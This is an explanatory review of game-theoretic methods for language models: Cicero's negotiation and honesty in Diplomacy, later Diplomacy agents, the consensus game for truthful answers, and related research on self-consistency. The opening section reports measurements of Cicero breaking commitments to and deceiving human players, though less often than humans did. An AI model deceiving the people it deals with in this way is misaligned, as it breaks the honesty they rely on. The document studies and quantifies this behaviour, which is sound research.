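The few striking cases in the transcripts show that Cicero could deceive, but not how often it did. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in 24 new games. People filled 69 of the 168 seats, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. This time the players knew they faced an agent. Before each negotiation they entered the moves they planned, and they marked the messages they sent and received as truthful or not. A program then compared what each player had promised with the orders that followed.

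| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By these figures, Cicero broke commitments less often per message than people did, but it sent about twice as many messages per seat. Per seat, and including promises to other copies of Cicero, it broke about 1.3 commitments and a person broke about 1.4. In a check of the detector, only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it misses betrayed alliances in which no one promised a particular move. The data therefore support calling Cicero "largely honest" compared with human Diplomacy players, but not the claim that it never backstabs.

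Cicero's honesty evidently didn't earn it the trust or honesty of its opponents. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero and in 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor judges, since they correctly identified only five lies by other people in the whole study. They also lied more to Cicero. About 5% of their messages to it (273) were deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to other people (45).

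Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 by chance, so its lead is clear but smaller than the raw count suggests. Its strength seems to lie mostly in its moves. In another 180 games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies communicate and varied what they could send. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Conversation may matter more in games with people, but the persuasion figures also suggest that Cicero's strength is mostly in its moves. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero knows what moves to make but doesn't react much to what other players say.

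This fits a limitation that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Cicero reasoned about dialogue only through its effect on the current turn's moves, and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Such an agent can coordinate an attack well without being able to build trust. Cicero's league results are therefore strong evidence that planning with piKL works, but much weaker evidence that Cicero negotiates well.

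### Diplomacy agents since Cicero

Later work has kept only part of Cicero's method. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model for no-press Diplomacy and report that it beat Cicero in that version with, by their estimate, 1.5% of the training data. Their model still depends on Jacob's line of work, because they ran piKL with a human-imitation policy as the anchor to estimate the value of moves, and trained the language model on the results. In effect, they used the search that Cicero performed during play to help prepare training data.

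Full-press play, however, no longer requires piKL or a collection of human Diplomacy games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets general language models negotiate and give orders without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models scored higher on average, although error rates ranged from 6% to 14%.

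Some strong planners were weaker at negotiation. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points of game score without negotiation, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 with it. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that the scores of OpenAI's earlier o1 fell sharply once players could talk, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. All the models' messages almost always matched their stated objectives, but most models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so current ones may not share their weaknesses.

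A general language model has also learned English and many human bargaining habits from a vast amount of human writing before it plays Diplomacy. It therefore still depends on human data, even though it can play without Cicero's special dataset and explicit penalty. The results of *Democratizing Diplomacy* don't show whether such a player could match Cicero's record against people, because the opponents were copies of one small model.

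## The consensus game for truthful answers from language models

A language model can be used on a factual question as a generator, which produces an answer, or as a discriminator, which judges whether an answer is correct. The two often give conflicting results. For example, the same model may name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace and then classify that answer as incorrect. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) try to reconcile the two uses without retraining the model. They use the same mathematics as in the Diplomacy agents, but take the anchor policies from the language model's own probabilities instead of from human games.

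Each question starts a new game with a fixed list of candidate answers, which are either the options in a multiple-choice test or answers sampled from the model. A fair coin toss decides whether the generator should send a correct or an incorrect answer, and only the generator sees the result. The generator then sends one candidate to the discriminator, which guesses the result of the toss. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

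Write v for the side of the coin (correct or incorrect), y for the answer, and π_G and π_D for the policies of the generator and the discriminator. The expected payoff is then

½ · Σ π_G(y | v) · π_D(v | y),

where the sum runs over both sides of the coin and all the candidates. Each player also loses λ times the divergence of its own policy from its anchor.

The payoff doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so the players could score every time by treating "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one. Only the anchors connect the game to what the model has learned about Obama.

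To build the generator's anchor, the researchers prompt the model once for an answer and once for an incorrect answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 under either prompt, while Canberra gets 0.3 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Sydney scores higher under the first prompt only because the model tends to mention it whatever the prompt. For each city, the researchers divide the first probability by the sum of the two, which gives 0.5 for Sydney and 0.75 for Canberra. They then rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives Sydney 0.4 and Canberra 0.6. A similar step for the discriminator corrects for a tendency to label every answer correct.

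Both players adjust their policies with piKL for 5,000 rounds, which takes about a fifth of a second per question. The method, equilibrium-ranking, then ranks the candidates by either player's final policy.

*Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) uses the same mathematics to model how people infer more than a phrase's literal meaning, with the default meanings of words as the anchor. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.960 with human judgments in four small reference games, compared with 0.951 for a leading alternative. It also identified the colour a speaker meant in 83.6% of cases, compared with 83.4% for the alternative.

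### How a false answer can survive

The penalty does not always remove false agreements. A small example shows this by applying the paper's update rule to invented starting beliefs, with λ set to 0.1, the default in the paper's experiments.

The two candidate answers are Honolulu and Chicago. When the generator should answer correctly, it starts with probability 0.4 for Honolulu and 0.6 for Chicago, and when it should answer incorrectly, it starts with 0.6 for Honolulu and 0.4 for Chicago. The discriminator starts with probability 0.8 of calling Honolulu correct and 0.3 of calling Chicago correct.

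At a regularised equilibrium, the generator's odds are its anchor odds multiplied by *e* raised to the power of d / (2λ), where d is how much more likely the discriminator is to call one answer correct than the other. With λ at 0.1, a discriminator that is nearly certain of one answer multiplies the generator's odds by almost 150. The discriminator responds to the generator in the same way, so each player's confidence feeds the other's. Two very different outcomes are self-consistent:

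| | Starting belief | Honolulu outcome | Chicago outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator picks Honolulu when it should be correct | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Discriminator calls Honolulu correct | 0.80 | over 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Discriminator calls Chicago correct | 0.30 | under 0.01 | 0.98 |

In either outcome, neither player could do better by changing its own policy, even counting the penalty, so the outcome the game reaches depends on the starting beliefs and the path of the updates. Here the updates lead to Honolulu because the discriminator prefers it more strongly than the generator prefers Chicago. If the discriminator had also favoured Chicago, by 0.8 to 0.3, the same updates would have made Chicago almost certain.

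A heavier penalty would help in this example. When λ is above about 0.17, only the Honolulu outcome remains, though the generator picks Honolulu with lower probability (0.86 at λ = 0.2).

piKL's guarantee of closeness to the anchor is as weak here as it was in Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1 it allows a divergence of about 10, while complete certainty in Chicago puts the generator at only 0.5 and the discriminator at no more than 1.6. Jacob and colleagues point out that, because the players share a payoff, a small change to the penalty would ensure that their policies settle at a regularised Nash equilibrium. That would still leave open which one.

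### Results on the LLaMA models

The researchers tested the method on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of language models. Current models are far stronger, so the scores now matter mainly as a test of the idea. In the table, ordinary ranking means choosing the candidate the model gives the highest probability, and the last column uses the discriminator's final policy.

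| Test and model | Ordinary ranking | Normalised generator alone | Discriminator alone | Equilibrium-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam subjects), 7B | 30.4% | 30.5% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), 7B | 47.3% | 56.5% | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension), 13B | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless replies), 13B | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

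On ARC-Challenge, equilibrium-ranking gained 11 points over ordinary ranking. The normalised generator alone gained 9.2 of those points, so most of the improvement did not depend on playing the game.

The game seems to improve on its two starting policies. Across six multiple-choice tests and both model sizes, equilibrium-ranking beat the better of the two in 10 of 12 cases, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. MMLU with the larger model is a clear example, since neither starting policy did much better than ordinary ranking there. But the experiments don't include a simple combination of the two normalised scores. The nearest baseline multiplies the model's raw probabilities, so multiplying the normalised ones might have done as well as the game.

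Later work helps to explain why normalisation was so effective. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, observe that a generator's probabilities mix up an answer's correctness with how common its wording is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" may both be right, but people say the first far more often. They prove that, for an idealised agent with consistent beliefs, the odds that it judges an answer correct depend on the ratio of the answer's probability when the agent should be correct to its probability when the agent should be incorrect. The result includes another factor, which they assume is close to 1. The normalised generator in the consensus game ranks answers in the same order as this ratio.

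They also tested the correction on newer models. With Gemma-2-9B, it raised the chance that a correct example of a category outscored an incorrect one from 67% to 81%. With Gemma-4-31B, it raised the corresponding figure for Python programs from 66% to 71%.

The comparison with much larger models attracted the most attention. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-7B with equilibrium-ranking beat both LLaMA-65B, at 56.0%, and Google's PaLM-540B, at 53.0%. The larger models' scores came from their ordinary answers, without equilibrium-ranking, so the comparison is between decoding methods (ways of getting an answer out of a model) as well as between models. LLaMA-7B with the normalised generator alone also beat both larger models. The result shows that ordinary ranking left much of the small model's knowledge unused, but the larger models may have had unused knowledge too.

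On tasks where the model wrote its own answers, the gains were mostly small. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-7B scored 33.4% with ordinary decoding and 34.3% or 34.6% with equilibrium-ranking, depending on which player ranked the answers. The standard deviation across runs was as high as 1.0. The 13B model improved from 33.1% to as much as 39.8%, but its discriminator alone reached 39.1%.

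On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, equilibrium-ranking scored 15.1% with the smaller model and 23.0% with the larger. A majority vote among sampled solutions scored 14.7% and 22.5%, so the differences are within about one standard deviation. MIT News acknowledged that the system struggled with maths and attributed this to its inability to generate wrong answers, which the game requires on one outcome of the coin toss.

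### Reception and the "two branches"

The paper won a best-paper award at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023 and a spotlight at ICLR 2024. Shayegan Omidshafiei, chief scientific officer of the robotics company Field AI, told Quanta Magazine that it was one of the first papers to tackle self-consistency in language models and did so in a "clever and systematic way". Ahmad Beirami of Google Research called it "a totally different paradigm". Beirami's claim is harder to support than Omidshafiei's praise for the paper's novelty, because much of the gain came from normalisation.

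By then Jacob was working on a second game, tentatively named the ensemble game, in which a strong language model plays with at least one smaller model as an ally and another as an adversary. The strong model scores one point for matching the ally's answer and another for differing from the adversary's. Preliminary tests suggested that the game could improve even a strong model without further training. No paper on the game seems to have followed, and the abstract of Jacob's thesis, which MIT CSAIL posted for his defence that August, doesn't mention it.

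Ian Gemp and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had meanwhile used game theory to make language models better negotiators. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) turns a conversation into a game in which each move is an instruction to a language model, such as to sound assertive or to propose meeting on Tuesday. Another language model estimates what each side gains from the finished conversation. A regret-minimisation algorithm then works out which instruction to give at each turn.

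The researchers generated 200 games for each of three tasks: debating, scheduling meetings and trading fruit. In the debates, which are scored 0 or 1, when neither player was following the solver, a player who switched to it gained 0.106 on average. When both were following it, a player who switched to something else gained only 0.024 on average. The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate new text for every branch of the game.

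Unlike Jacob's methods, it is also not anchored to human behaviour. When the researchers let the solver add new tones to the fruit-trading game, it added "angry" first. The two traders and the judge of their gains were all language models, so the experiment cannot show how well that tone would work on a person.

Jacob told Quanta Magazine that the two lines of research were branches of the same tree. His group used game theory to improve language models on general tasks, while Gemp's turned everyday situations into games to help with strategic decisions. He hoped that "in a year or two, these two branches will converge", meaning by May 2026.

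The first branch has grown and moved from decoding into training. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, describe a family of methods that began with Nash learning from human feedback. Training on human preferences usually gives each response a single score, which can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning instead looks for the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the response that a model of human preferences favours. Later versions made the method more general or reduced the computation it needs.

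*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to convergence. It treats safety training as a game between an attacking model and a defending one, instead of the usual sequence of writing hostile prompts and then training against them. The game is strategic, like Gemp's, and is meant to improve the model itself, like Jacob's. Gemp and colleagues had named training as the next step for their method. The forecast was therefore about half right. Game theory has become a way to train language models, but training against an attacker is still some distance from a general method that makes a model both a better negotiator and more accurate.

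### Agreement and truth

The main objection to the consensus game is that a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that if the generator offers a false answer as correct, a discriminator that privately judges it false may still get a higher reward by accepting it.

To fix this, they use several discriminators built on different language models and reward each one according to how its labels relate to those of the others. For each pair, the method counts how often each of the four possible combinations of labels occurs. Suppose two discriminators both label four answers correct and four others incorrect, and disagree once in each direction. The score for this batch is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If one of them had labeled every answer correct, the score would have been zero, so agreeing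 regardless of the answer is not rewarded. The reward is the product of the scores from two batches. Chen and colleagues report that the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on tests including ARC and MMLU.

This removes one kind of false agreement, but "truthful" here means that a discriminator reports its own judgment, so discriminators that share a misconception will report it faithfully. A discriminator that reverses all its verdicts also gets the same payoff as an honest one, because the reversal flips the sign of both scores and leaves their product unchanged. The researchers keep the policies close to a reference policy, such as honest reporting, so their game still depends on that reference to settle what the verdicts mean.

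Jacob and colleagues answer the objection with their results, in which coherence and accuracy improved together. On ARC-Challenge with LLaMA-7B, the accuracies of the generator and discriminator began nearly 14 points apart and ended within half a point of each other, both higher than either had been at the start. This would be expected if the two make partly different mistakes, since a correct answer is then more likely to score well with both.

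HHH is a counterexample. With LLaMA-13B, the discriminator alone scored 69.2%, and playing the game with the weaker generator lowered the score to 61.1%. The researchers raised it to 70.6% by setting λ to 1 for the discriminator and 0.01 for the generator, which effectively made the generator defer to the discriminator. This worked because the discriminator was more accurate, which they could establish only by scoring against known answers. The test has only 200 questions, so the 1.4-point gain over the discriminator alone amounts to about three questions.

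More recent models still sometimes disagree with their own outputs when asked to judge them. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own single examples of a concept, but 0.60 when judging their own lists of examples. On the lists, GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 and Opus 4.5 0.42.

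They then compared consistency with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Most of the overall link also depended on one test of whether a model accepts incomplete reasoning. The study therefore doesn't show that making a model more consistent makes it less accurate, but it does show that a buyer shouldn't assume the more consistent of two models will make fewer mistakes.

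Training for consistency works better when some of the answers have labels. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B on labelled examples and also trained it to rank Python programs consistently with its own judgments. Before training, a correct program outscored an incorrect one 73% of the time. Training on the labels alone raised this to 85%, and adding the consistency objective raised it to 94%. The model's judgments also became more accurate. This supports Jacob and colleagues' view that coherence can improve accuracy, at least when outside evidence constrains the model's judgments. However, the researchers measured how the model ranked existing programs, and did not show that its own first attempts at writing programs got better.

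Andreas, Jacob's former supervisor, later co-wrote *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for self-consistency. *Self-CTRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its behaviour matches its own account of that behaviour. The method can adjust both the account and the behaviour or hold one fixed, for example to stop a model's stated principles from drifting while its behaviour changes to fit them. The two values of λ play a similar role in the consensus game, and someone still has to decide which side to trust more.
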